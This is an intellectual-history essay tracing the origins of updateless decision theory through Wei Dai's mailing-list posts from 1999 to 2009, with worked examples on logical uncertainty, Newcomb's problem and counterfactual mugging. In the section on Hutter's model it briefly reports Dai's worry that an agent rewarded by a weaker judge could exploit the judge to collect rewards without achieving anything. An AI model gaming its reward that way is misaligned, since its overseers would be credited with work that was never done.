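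Matolcsi finds it hard to be so tolerant. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he considers a man who gives a 50 per cent probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room, and thinks this must be wrong in some important sense. But he also rejects Garrabrant's solution because, as Matolcsi (2026) says in *An Attempted Synthesis on Probabilities and Infinities*, he does not love mathematics enough to base his values on simplicity. He prefers to divide his concern among many weightings, including one that favours dramatic worlds, and tries to recover an orderly world from his observations.

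Matolcsi does this by choosing a policy. Suppose you care about worlds with many dragons and about worlds with none. A good policy for both is to get a sword only if you have seen many dragons. You have seen none, so you don't get one. In the same way, someone who sees simple physical laws should mostly do what is best for simple worlds, because his actions have the most effect there. Matolcsi also limits how much value each weighting can contribute. If he learned that space contains a hundred times as many stars as he had thought, a weighting with 2 per cent of his concern would still have 2 per cent. He regards this limit as crucial, since otherwise a weighting with enough people in it could outweigh all the others.

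The policy works well for worlds that already look different from ours, but less well for one of Matolcsi's own examples, a world in which the sun rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. Until that date, its inhabitants see what we see, so someone who cares mainly about such worlds would follow the same branch of the policy as we do and still prepare for darkness. We could call that person wrong only by saying that they care about the wrong worlds. Matolcsi's method makes it reasonable to expect order for people who start out caring somewhat about simple worlds and little about worlds with a hidden deadline.

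*Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT". Causal and evidential decision theory can use the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, but UDT also needs the prior the agent began with, which a decision problem does not supply. In a part of the essay he describes as unfinished, Demski suggests that even updating may depend on what an agent cares about. An agent that cares only about the real world, but is unsure which world that is, may reasonably stop caring about a world once observations rule that world out. An agent that is certain of its values from the start has no such reason to stop, and continues to choose for all the worlds it cared about before it observed anything.

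## Making a choice inside mathematics that cannot change

An agent that chooses for many worlds has to work out what each of its options would lead to. In Tegmark's ensemble, however, the axioms already settle which option it takes. Suppose an agent that knows every logical truth must accept or refuse a bet. It may still be unsure which structure it is in, but it knows what all its instances do in all of them. If they accept, then "my instances refuse" is as false as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent has no consistent account of what would have happened if they had refused, and it cannot compare the two options.

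Real agents can deliberate because they have not worked out all of mathematics. As far as such an agent knows, its program may give either answer. This kind of uncertainty about mathematical facts is called logical uncertainty. In August 2002 Dai told the list that if the multiverse consists of all logically consistent universes, a decision theory for it has to assume that agents lack logical omniscience, meaning that they do not know every consequence of what they know. Standard probability theory assumes the opposite, since it gives every theorem a probability of one.

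### A digit of pi that nobody has computed

Dai had raised the problem on the Extropians list on 27 March 1999, before he connected it with choice. In his example, you wake up in a universe of 20 people. Ten have the numbers 0 to 9, one each. The other ten all have the same number, the 100!-th decimal digit of pi. You see only your own number and have to guess the digit, which you cannot compute. Dai thought you should guess your own number, and asked which principles of reasoning could justify this.

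Yudkowsky replied that eleven people hold the right digit and nine hold a wrong one, so your digit is probably right. Bostrom derived the same answer from the self-sampling assumption (SSA). He called reasoning under computational limits "a very underdeveloped field" and doubted that much of it would apply to this problem.

The argument needs a prior probability for each digit as well as a count of people. Before you look at your number, you have an 11/20 chance of holding the right digit, whatever it is. But suppose you then see a 7, and your earlier probability for 7 was *p*. Eleven people hold a 7 if the digit is 7, and one does otherwise, so your new probability for 7 is 11*p*/(11*p* + 1 − *p*). This is 55 per cent if *p* is 1/10, but only 10 per cent if *p* is 1/100. Standard probability theory can't supply these priors, because it gives the true digit a probability of one and the other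 nine a probability of zero.

Dai next asked whether it always makes sense to reason as if an unsolved computational problem had a probability distribution over its answers, and where that distribution comes from. Bostrom answered that one can find a person's subjective probability by asking what odds they would bet at. This method doesn't show which distribution the person should have.

On 1 April Dai used the same digit to test SIA. A machine computes the digit and creates one person if it is odd and ten if it is even. If you find yourself in this universe, the probability of "even" under SIA is 10/11. Bostrom had used a coin in a similar example, but Dai preferred the digit because he did not have to explain what makes a coin fair. Bostrom did not see how the change helped decide whether SIA is true. Dai thought it made SIA more obvious, at least to his intuition. He still wanted to modify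 SIA so that it would not make people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers. His version favours hypotheses on which observers make up a large fraction of the universe's history.

Two months later Dai asked the program Mathematica for pi, and it displayed 3.14159. In a message that Finney quoted, Dai took this as evidence about the first six digits, because he would be very unlikely to see that display if they were different. Everyone who trusts a calculator reasons in roughly this way. But the argument uses the probability of an experience given that pi begins with other digits, which isn't true in any consistent world.

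### Lipman's box

In an April 2002 post, *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) asked how many people on the everything list shared his interest in decision theory "as it relates to the all universes hypothesis". He recommended two papers. In one, the physicist David Deutsch argued that quantum theory needs no special axiom about probability, because the axiom's practical consequences follow from the rest of the theory and the non-probabilistic part of decision theory. The other, by the economist Barton Lipman, was about agents who are not logically omniscient.

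One member, H J Ruhl, replied the same day that he found it impossible to support the concept of a decision. In his view, a universe reaches its next state either by computation or with the help of random information from outside. He argued that by the time someone seems to select the next state, the universe has already reached it.

Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) helps with Ruhl's problem because it shows how someone can be uncertain about the result of a choice even when logic fixes that result. Lipman imagines a person who may take either $100 or a box. The person reads on a blackboard that the box contains *f*(1) dollars, where *f*(*x*) is 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is *x*, and 200 otherwise. The box contains $200, but the person knows only the definition of *f*, not its value at 1. If he gives each digit a probability of 1/10, the box has an expected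 value of $180, but he may still prefer the certain $100.

Standard decision theory cannot describe his hesitation. It treats an option as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and a state is a complete and consistent description of how the world might be. The box contains $200 in every such state, so it is the same option as a gift of $200. To represent the doubt, one has to add what the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called "impossible possible worlds", inconsistent worlds that the person cannot rule out.

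Lipman saw several difficulties in adding every such world. Someone who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits would need at least 100,000 states, although only one is possible, and he would have to rank every option defined on them. Some states would be bizarre, such as one in which 200 times 1 is not 200. The theory also requires a person to have preferences about what to do after learning any given fact, but nobody can sensibly say what he would prefer after learning that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had given expected-utility theory its standard axioms, suspected in 1967 that removing logical omniscience would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

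Lipman therefore begins with a person's choices and works backwards to the impossible worlds. He assumes we know what the person would choose after receiving each consistent set of information. If two logically equivalent sets lead to different choices, the person has not noticed the equivalence, so Lipman adds a world in which one set is true and the other is not. He proves that, under fairly weak conditions, the person's choices then maximise expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds.

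One of these conditions requires that a person who finds X at least as informative as Y, and Y at least as informative as Z, also finds X at least as informative as Z. Someone with time for only one step of deduction may be able to get from X to Y, or from Y to Z, but not from X to Z. Lipman acknowledges that his theory cannot represent such a person. The theory also describes choices that someone already makes, so a person who is still undecided cannot use it to work out what probability to assign to a digit.

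### Hutter's alternative

Marcus Hutter replied to Dai's call on 24 April with his own model, which makes optimal decisions in any environment drawn from an unknown but computable probability distribution. He wrote that logic matters for agents with limited resources but "plays no role in the unrestricted model". The model represents the agent and its environment as two separate computers that exchange messages, so the agent's decision is an input to the environment rather than a fact within it. This avoids Ruhl's problem, but only because the agent is not part of the mathematics it reasons about.

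Dai objected to a different feature, which was that the environment has to judge how well the agent is doing and reward it accordingly. Unless the judging program is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can exploit its weaknesses to collect rewards without achieving anything. Dai compared such an agent to a drug addict. He wanted to put the goals into the agent itself. They would have to concern the internal state of the environment, because people care about things they will never see. He expected this to be very difficult, since there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs.

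### The framework of August 2002

On 11 August 2002 Dai posted "a framework for multiverse decision theory", which combined Lipman's inconsistent worlds with James Joyce's causal decision theory. He needed something more complex than Joyce's theory because the agent lacks logical omniscience and also doesn't know which universe or observer-moment it is in. The observer-moments it might be at can even have different utility functions, so Dai used the idea of equilibrium from game theory, as he had in his games with copies in July. The framework has these parts:

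| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | The set of strategies you can choose from |
| *a* | The strategy you are testing |
| *S* | A set of descriptions of the entire multiverse, including the history of every universe in it. You know that exactly one is true. The others may be false or even inconsistent. |
| *P*(*s*) | Your probability that description *s* is true, assuming that every observer-moment you might be at chooses *a* |
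| *M*_s | The observer-moments you might be at if *s* is true. *M* is the union of these sets for all *s*. |
| *Pm*_s(*m*) | The probability that you are at observer-moment *m* if *s* is true |
| *C*_s | A set of possible consequence functions. Each function *c* takes an observer-moment *m* and a strategy *a*′, and returns a pair ⟨*s*′, *m*′⟩. Here *s*′ is what *s* would be if *m* chose *a*′ while all the others in *M*_s still chose *a*, and *m*′ is the counterpart of *m* in *s*′. |
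| *Pc*_s(*c*) | The probability that *c* is the true consequence function if *s* is true |
| *u*_s(*m*) | The utility of *s* being true if you are *m* |

To test *a*, you assume that every other observer-moment you might be at chooses it, and calculate the expected utility of each strategy *a*′ in *A*, including *a* itself:

EU(*a*′) = Σ_s *P*(*s*) Σ_m *Pm*_s(*m*) Σ_c *Pc*_s(*c*) × *u*_s′(*m*′)

Here *s*′ and *m*′ are the pair that *c* returns for *m* and *a*′.

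If no other strategy has a higher expected utility than *a*, then *a* is an equilibrium, and you may choose it.

### The framework applied to two worlds

Dai gave no worked example, but Finney's version of Newcomb's problem from the previous month is easily adapted. Let the multiverse contain two worlds. World 1 is the trial run, a simulation of the subject. In world 2, the experimenter fills the boxes accordingly and the real subject chooses. There are two observer-moments, *m*₁ in the simulation and *m*₂ in the real world. They have identical experiences, and both care only about the money that the real subject receives. *S* contains four descriptions:

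| Description | *m*₁ takes | *m*₂ takes | Money in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| *s*₂ | Both | One box | $0 |
| *s*₃ | One box | Both | $1,001,000 |
| *s*₄ | Both | Both | $1,000 |

Suppose the probability of being at each observer-moment is 1/2, there is a single consequence function, and utility equals money. The test of "one box" assumes that everyone takes one box, so *P*(*s*₁) = 1 and taking one box is worth $1,000,000. Taking both boxes instead changes *s*₁ to *s*₂ if you are *m*₁ and to *s*₃ if you are *m*₂, so it is worth 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × $1,001,000 = $500,500. This is less than $1,000,000, so "one box" passes. The test of "both" assumes that everyone takes both boxes, which gives *s*₄ and $1,000. Switching to one box leads to *s*₃ if you are *m*₁ and to *s*₂ if you are *m*₂. That is worth $500,500 on average, which is more than $1,000, so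 "both" fails.

Both runs execute the same program on the same input, so the descriptions *s*₂ and *s*₃ cannot be true. The calculation still depends on them because the framework evaluates a change of strategy by changing one observer-moment and holding the other fixed.

The result also depends on *q*, the probability of being in the simulation. If everyone else takes one box, taking both is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000, which is more than $1,000,000 whenever *q* is below 1/1,001. "One box" then fails and "both" passes, so the subject ends up with $1,000. Such a low *q* is not far-fetched by the list's standards, since the experimenter might run the simulation on hardware that gives it very little measure, as in Dai's story of Alice and Bob. Someone who regards himself as both runs at once doesn't need *q*, because he compares *s*₁ with *s*₄ and takes one box.

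UDT later removed the parts of the framework that cause this trouble: the probability of being at each observer-moment, the causal consequence function, and the rule that the other observer-moments keep to *a*. Two days after posting the framework in 2002, Dai explained why he had included them. He said you can think of yourself as being at all the candidate observer-moments or at just one, and he had chosen the second approach because it also works when the interests of different observer-moments conflict. He considered the two approaches equivalent when there is no reason to expect an outcome that is worse for everyone than some alternative. The example with a low *q* does not meet that condition, even though both observer-moments want the same thing.

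### What the framework left open

Dai called it a framework because he had left many details unspecified. A full description of the multiverse would probably be infinitely long, so he suggested that each *s* might describe only the parts that matter to the decision. He also did not know how to derive the consequence functions, which contain everything the framework assumes about causation. The old questions about whether running an experience twice doubles its measure also applied to the probability of being at an observer-moment. Dai added that one can exchange this probability for utility, as with measure and concern.

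The greatest gap was how to calculate *P*. If the multiverse consists of all mathematical structures, each description is a long conjunction of mathematical statements, and we cannot hope to prove or disprove most of them. People do give such statements probabilities, as when computer scientists bet on whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. But Dai knew of no optimal method for assigning these probabilities.

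He had still not found one three years later. In *mathematical reasoning* (Dai 2005), a message to the AI mailing list SL4, he complained that work on impossible possible worlds had produced little beyond formalism and did not explain why we come to believe some unproved conjectures and not others. He also criticised two AI designs, a resource-limited version of Hutter's agent and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Each starts with a handwritten policy and changes it only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. If the first policy assumes that a conjecture is true, the machine keeps this assumption until it can prove the conjecture false. A cryptographer learns to trust a cipher because many people have failed to break it, but such a machine could not learn in this way.

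Dai considered the reply that a powerful enough AI could settle any conjecture that matters in practice, but he was not sure that it could. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had argued that many natural questions may be independent of the usual axioms, in which case no amount of computing power could prove or disprove them from those axioms.

### Five steps for a mathematical substructure

On 29 March 2006 Dai came back to choice in a much shorter message, which he later called a "proto-UDT". Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, began by asking whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence. He suggested approaching the question by imagining a part of a mathematical structure that makes rational decisions. Ideally it would proceed as follows:

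1. Identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to "me", meaning my current observer-moment.
2. Identify the mathematical structures that contain me as a substructure.
3. Decide which of these I care about.
4. For every option and every structure I care about, work out what would follow there from "me taking that option".
5. Compare the results across all these structures together, and choose the option whose results I like best.

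Dai conceded that some steps may be impossible for natural humans, but he proposed the procedure as an ideal for an AI or a computationally enhanced human. He saw no role in it for a distinction between physical and mathematical existence. An agent might decide in step 3 to care only about physical structures, but it could not tell which of the structures containing it are physical. Even if it could, Dai saw no reason it must ignore the others.

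This shows that an agent may ignore the difference, but not that every agent should. Someone who cares only about physical structures could weight the consequences in step 5 by his probability that each structure is physical. His decisions would then depend on his beliefs about physical existence.

### Can an agent predict its own decision?

Brent Meeker objected that the procedure seems to assume a dualism, in which you are a mathematical structure and also stand outside it, caring and making decisions. Dai replied that he is himself a structure that cares and makes decisions. He suspected that the procedure looked dualist because people thought an agent that treated itself as mathematics could deduce its decision without going through the steps of making it. Dai argued that this is impossible, because if there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, one could build an AI that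 applies the method to itself and does the opposite of the prediction. The method would be wrong about this AI, so no such method exists, and an agent can learn what it will decide only by deciding.

The argument has the same form as the standard proof that no program solves the halting problem. It shows that no method can give every agent a correct prediction of its own decision in time to act on it. Dai's conclusion goes further, but the argument does not rule out that a particular agent could correctly predict itself. For example, an AI that applies the method to itself and then does whatever the method predicts would make every prediction come true. The argument also does not rule out someone else predicting the defiant AI, as long as the AI does not see the prediction first.

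An agent can close the gap by adopting the defiance as a rule: if it ever proves that it will choose some option, it chooses a different one. If its proofs are reliable, it will never find such a proof. This protection is useful because step 4 requires the agent to deduce the consequences of every option, including those it will not take, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement. If the agent could prove in advance that it will refuse a bet, it could also prove that accepting leads to ruin, or to a fortune. It might then refuse *because* of the proof of ruin, and refusing would make that proof correct however good the bet is. The abstract of *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) mentions a more general problem: assuming logical omniscience creates contradictions when the environment can contain descriptions of the agent.

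So Meeker's objection has an answer, but a more limited one than Dai gave. An agent can be a piece of mathematics and still deliberate, as long as it cannot work out the result before it finishes deliberating.

### Finding oneself in mathematics

Bruno Marchal objected to the first step because he considered it "absolutely impossible" to identify the structure that corresponds to an observer-moment as experienced from within. One might identify a description of it from the outside, but only "by guess and chance". Even then, the second step would produce infinitely many structures that no one could name. Marchal thought Dai would first have to derive the laws of physics from the hypothesis that we are computations. On that condition, he accepted the procedure as an ideal.

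His distinction matters less for an AI than for a person. An AI may have a copy of its program and a record of its inputs, which together describe it from the outside. It can search for places where the program runs without knowing how this description relates to its experience, if it has any. But it has to trust that the copy is accurate, which is perhaps what Marchal meant by a guess. In 2009 Dai assumed that the agent has access to its own source code.

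Another participant, who signed as Tom, asked why discussions about the nature of reality keep returning to preference, pleasure and pain, and whether Dai's approach could do without them. Most of the approach does not need them, because identifying structures and deducing consequences are mathematical tasks. Preferences enter only in steps 3 and 5, but without those steps the agent would have no reason to choose one option over another.

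### From the framework to the five steps

Dai did not mention the earlier framework in 2006, but the two proposals have parts that correspond:

| | August 2002 | March 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | One observer-moment, with a probability of being each candidate | The structure that corresponds to "me" |
| Which worlds count | All those in descriptions with positive probability | Structures that contain me and that I care about |
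| What a choice changes | Whatever the causal consequence function specifies | Whatever one can deduce from my taking the option |
| Other instances of the agent | They keep to the strategy under test | Not mentioned |
| Values | A utility for each observer-moment, which may conflict | One preference over all the consequences together |
| Mathematical facts one does not know | Probabilities for descriptions, including inconsistent ones | Not mentioned |
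| Rule of choice | Choose a strategy that is an equilibrium | Take the option with the best consequences overall |

The change in the first row accounts for several of the others. In July 2002 Dai told Marchal that being inside a universe means having a causal relationship with it, which lets you affect it through your decisions. In 2006 he required only that the universe contain you. If a structure contains the same substructure in two places, the natural reading of "me taking that option" covers both, although Dai does not say so. On this reading, the subject in the two-world example deduces that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. He doesn't need *q* or the impossible descriptions *s*₂ and *s*₃. He doesn't need an equilibrium either, because only one chooser remains, with one set of preferences.

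Step 2 is still too narrow. Suppose the experimenter predicts the subject's choice from a theorem about the subject's program, without running it. The experimenter's world may then contain no copy of the subject's observer-moment when the experimenter fills the boxes. If the real subject lives in another world and cares about the money in the experimenter's world, step 2 makes him ignore a world that his choice affects.

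The five steps also left out the part of the framework that dealt with mathematical ignorance. An agent that can deduce every consequence has no use for probabilities, but the reply to Meeker works only if the agent cannot deduce everything. Such an agent will often get no answer from step 4 and must then estimate how likely each consequence is. Dai brought such estimates back in 2009 under the name "mathematical intuition".

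## The 2009 formulation and what it added

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string, Y, which is its decision. "Run S" doesn't answer how to choose Y, because the aim is to find out what S should be.

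### The algorithm

The builders of S give it a list of programs that it cares about: P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each of these world programs stands for a possible universe and may call S as a subroutine. The builders also supply a utility function, U, which assigns a value to every combination of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. An execution history is the complete record of what a program does when it runs, so E1 contains everything that happens in the universe P1. When S receives X, it goes through four steps:

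1. It lists the outputs it could return.
2. For each output Y, it considers what would happen in the world programs if S returned Y on input X. It cannot deduce everything, so a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" supplies a probability distribution, P_Y, over the combinations of histories.
3. It multiplies the probability of each combination by its utility and adds up the results.
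4. It returns the output with the highest total.

In symbols, S returns

Y* = argmax_Y Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

where the sum runs over all combinations of histories and "argmax" means the Y that makes the sum largest.

In the simplest case, S's output affects a world program that calls S with input X. The program receives Y, and S can trace what the program does next. A world program may instead contain a different subroutine that always gives the same result as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. Choosing Y also determines what these subroutines return, and Dai calls such effects logical consequences. They let S account for a distant predictor that reasons about S without running it, which Dai's 2006 procedure did not allow.

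S looks for every place where a world depends on its output for X and chooses for all of them together, as Dai's oracle did in 2001. It does this without determining which of its instances it is, so it needs none of the parts that caused problems in Dai's 2002 framework.

The formula also has no separate term for measure. If what you want in one universe doesn't depend on what happens in another, you can write U as a weighted sum, *w*₁*u*₁(E1) + *w*₂*u*₂(E2) and so on. Dai notes that the weights then form a probability distribution over the world programs, but they can equally express how much you care about each one. The formula doesn't require such a sum, so someone who wants variety across universes can have a utility function that no weighted sum expresses. Dai had defended this freedom against Finney and Standish in 2002.

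The post specifies what an ideal agent should compute, but nobody could have run the algorithm in 2009. Dai had no method for building the mathematical intuition it required, and he called logical uncertainty an open problem. Another open problem he named was how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He was also not sure that maximising expected utility is the right response to mathematical uncertainty, and described it as a temporary placeholder.

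### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted on LessWrong in March, contains the example that best separates this algorithm from its rivals. Omega, a being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. You will get nothing in return. But if the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay after tails.

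Dai swaps the two sides of the coin and turns the story into a short world program, which he runs once for each way the coin can land:

- The AI starts with a balance of $100.
- If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the program subtracts $100 from the balance.
- If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction procedure to find out what S returns on the input "heads". If the prediction is "give $100", the program adds $10,000.

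With a perfect predictor and equal weights for heads and tails, the AI's two possible outputs lead to these balances:

| Output of S on the input "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

S therefore pays. An agent that updates on what it has seen gives tails a probability of zero, compares losing $0 with losing $100, and refuses. Both agents know that the coin landed heads, but S still counts the tails balance because Omega's prediction after tails depends on what S returns after heads.

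The predictor does not have to be perfect. Paying costs $100 if the coin lands heads and raises the chance of receiving $10,000 if it lands tails. The two cases have equal weight, so S should return "give $100" whenever doing so raises that chance by more than one percentage point. The mathematical intuition has to estimate this difference.

Some readers had already rejected this conclusion in the discussion of *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* in June. One wrote that you should keep the $100 because the game is over, and that giving up money in one branch cannot earn you any in another. Another reader thought the puzzle mixed up two mathematical problems. A program that pays has an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100 if you write it before the toss, but it loses $100 if you write it afterwards. The two problems have different solutions, and he saw no reason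 to look for one program that solves both.

Nesov answered that whatever you could write after the toss, you could also have written before it as a conditional instruction. This is true, but it does not oblige someone who has seen the coin to follow the instruction that looked best beforehand. The case for paying depends on still caring about a world that your evidence has ruled out. In Dai's program, S pays because its utility function gives half the weight to what happens after tails, even after S has learned that the coin landed heads. An agent whose utility function gave the tails world no weight would refuse under the same formula.

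### How ordinary updating reappears

Dai explains how S can learn from an input X without updating. S can ignore any world program that never calls it with X and does not depend on its output in some other way. Such a world contributes the same amount to the total whatever S returns, so it cannot change which output is best.

Suppose S cares equally about four worlds, and only two of them depend on what it returns for X. If an output is worth *a* in one of these and *b* in the other, its total is *a*/4 + *b*/4 plus a constant from the remaining worlds. An agent that updates would drop the remaining worlds and use *a*/2 + *b*/2. Both agents rank all outputs in the same order here. Their rankings can differ only if a world that conflicts with the evidence still depends on the output, as the tails world does in counterfactual mugging.

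Dai's second example illustrates this. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and before the world program draws each ball, S must state the probability that it is red. S's input is the colours of the balls drawn so far. After each draw, S's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a cautious one. The world program takes a number between 1 and 10! (3,628,800), which fixes the order of the ten balls, and S's goal is to maximise its average score over all these numbers.

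Consider what S should return after one red ball. Its answer makes a difference only in the runs that began with red. In these runs, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the next ball is red in 4/9 of them. If S answers *p*, its average score for that draw is

4/9 × log₂ *p* + 5/9 × log₂(1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* = 4/9. A Bayesian would reach the same number by conditioning on the first draw. S gets there without changing any weights, because its answer to "red" has no effect on the runs that began with white.

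S should always answer with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In the sample run that Dai printed, S's first answers were 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, and its total score was about −7.98. Any other order of colours would have given the same total, because this strategy gives each of the 252 possible sequences a probability of 1/252, and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98. An agent that learned nothing and always answered 1/2 would score −10.

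Dai added that S could find good answers by brute force, generating random functions from histories to predictions, calculating the average score of each, and keeping the best. This method evaluates complete policies, while the formula evaluates one output for one input. Dai assumed at the time that both would give the same answers.

### The June 2009 argument

Two months earlier, in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai had worked out why the usual expected utility calculation fails for agents with copies. The axiom of independence lets an agent value an option's consequences in each possible state separately. But under indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world, the possibilities all exist together.

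How much you value an outcome at one of these places can depend on what happens at the others, as in Dai's example of the two vaccines. What one instance does can also physically change what another gets. In that case, it makes no sense even to speak of the consequences of a choice at one place.

Describing the consequences for the whole world, as Dai did with the vaccines, solves the problem but leaves no use for the axiom. The axiom concerns mixtures of the form "A with probability *p*, otherwise C". If A and C each describe everything that happens in the same world, they cannot both be true, and the mixture makes no sense.

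Dai had faced the same difficulty with the television and the stereo in July 2002, when he kept the probabilities and turned to game theory. This time he concluded that the probability of being at a place would need a new meaning within a broader decision theory. He thought that until someone supplied one, it was unclear what people were disagreeing about in Sleeping Beauty.

This argument covers copies in one world, but not counterfactual mugging, where the coin cannot land both ways. Nesov extended it in the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, where he wrote that independence is only an approximation for every kind of uncertainty, "as possible worlds can trade with each other". One reply explained this with a world that has an even chance of producing agent A or agent B. Each agent can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other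 values. If each serves itself, the expected amount for each set of values is 1/2. If each serves the other, it is 3/2. Each agent's values are therefore better served in expectation if both agents take each other into account, even though only one of them will ever exist.

Dai found the implications "fairly radical". He asked whether all sufficiently reflective agents in all possible worlds should then adopt a single set of preferences as a compromise, and whether probabilities still had a role. Nesov answered that an agent's probability of existing affects how much weight the others give its preferences. The August formula has a utility function that covers all the worlds at once, but it does not include such compromises between agents. The formula ranks options by their global consequences, as Dai had proposed in June for copies, and extends this to worlds that cannot all be actual, as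 Nesov had suggested.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had been referring to his timeless decision theory (TDT) on LessWrong without explaining it. He was saving it for a doctoral thesis or another publication, and he used the underlying problem as a test for people who wanted to do AI research. Dai gave this delay as a reason for writing *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Within a week of that post, Yudkowsky published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

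The summary explains the main idea with two pocket calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you know the exact initial state of each. The standard theory of causation represents a situation as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. It implies that once you know everything that could have influenced either display, looking at one should tell you nothing more about the other. But if you haven't done the multiplication yourself and you see 56,088 on the Mars calculator, you conclude at once that the Venus calculator shows the same number.

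Yudkowsky accounts for this by adding a node to the graph for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. He treats a decision the same way, giving the agent's graph a node for the output of the abstract computation the agent is carrying out. To evaluate an option, the agent imagines setting this node to that option and follows the arrows to every instance, simulation and prediction that depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, one of these arrows leads to the experimenter's prediction, so the agent takes one box.

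Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on the treatment of logical consequences, which he called the key insight in moving to his own theory, TDT. The two theories differ mainly in how their agents use evidence. A TDT agent takes account of what it has observed before reasoning about its decision node. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, such an agent gives tails no weight after seeing heads and refuses to pay. Yudkowsky acknowledged he did not know how to handle the problem, and noted that it remains if an unknown binary digit of pi replaces the coin. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved it.

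TDT is more specific about logical links, which it represents as arrows in a graph, while Dai leaves them entirely to the mathematical intuition. But Yudkowsky listed cases that his graphs could not yet fully represent, including computations that depend on other computations or reason about them without simulating them exactly.

### The testimony about origins

In the post's only sentence about its sources, Dai says he is combining ideas from LessWrong with "a few of my own". He doesn't mention the everything list. Apart from an example about Tegmark's multiverse near the end, nothing in the post suggests that the theory had origins before 2009.

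After Yudkowsky recognised his own idea in the post, Dai looked up his 2001 message about the oracle and commented that he seemed to have had the essential idea already. He thought he had not pursued it because he was less interested in AI then and expected an AI to be able to come up with such ideas by itself. In another comment, he recalled thinking in 2001 that this was "a really alien way of reasoning" and that probably nobody would be able to practise it. He also told Yudkowsky that they had arrived at logical consequences from different directions. For Dai, the idea "fell out of Tegmark's multiverse", because if all mathematical structures exist, it is hard to see what the consequences of a choice could be if not logical ones.

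This is good evidence, because Dai gave it in the discussion of the post itself and dated messages from 2001 and 2006 support it. He also asked Yudkowsky why he had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which suggests that Dai had not got this part from the hints on LessWrong. But he judged the 2001 message in hindsight, when he reread it, and the history is less direct than his remark implies. In 2002 he withdrew the idea of choosing for all copies at once, partly restored it three days later, and then forgot the exchange with Finney. The oracle also had no way to deal with mathematical facts that it could not work out.

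Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating. When Yudkowsky attributed counterfactual mugging to the computer scientist Gary Drescher, Dai corrected him, saying that both the problem and the solution without updating were Nesov's. Dai claimed only to have understood the solution and restated it more clearly. Nesov said he had been talking about this approach for months and had devised the problem specifically to show where it applies.

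Dai may have been too modest. The altruist in his February 2003 message also kept his original probabilities after seeing a printout, but he believed all the branches were real and cared about the people in them, so he had an obvious reason not to drop any. In Nesov's problem, the other outcome of the coin toss never happened, yet an agent still does better on average if it is disposed to pay. Dai had not posed such a case on the list. Nesov's problem made refusing to update look like a general rule rather than only a consequence of believing in many universes.

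Others had reached the same rule. In the discussion, Drescher described a similar case from his book *Good and Real*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to May 2006. He had argued that in a version of Newcomb's problem where you can see that the large box is empty, you should still give up the $1,000 and use the coin's original probabilities. He thought Nesov's version made the point more simply. Another commenter reported that he and a colleague had noticed the rule about four months before Nesov posted it. They had not written it up properly, partly because it assumes an agent that knows every logical truth and so does not address logical uncertainty.

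Dai's 2012 list of the problems that motivated UDT supports the view that the theory had a mixed origin. It includes Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and counterfactual mugging, but also the doomsday argument, Sleeping Beauty and the question of how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist. Dai compiled the list almost three years after the post, and he did not specify in it which problem led to which part of the theory. The dated messages and the comments of August 2009 are better evidence of that.

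### Are two strangers' choices linked?

If one copy of a program returns Y, the other clearly does too, but the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory* soon turned to agents that are only similar to each other. Dai imagined Omega asking two people to each build an AI. The AIs first face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging separately, then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each person receives his own AI's total score.

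Dai held that the two people decide independently, so each does better if his AI defects. But if both AIs use TDT, they will treat their choices as linked and cooperate. Each person would therefore want to add an exception for this game to his AI's decision theory, and Dai took this as a sign that the theory was not final. He tried out an alternative in which an AI does whatever its creator would have chosen, given time to write down the best output for every possible input. If the creator reasons causally, such an AI takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

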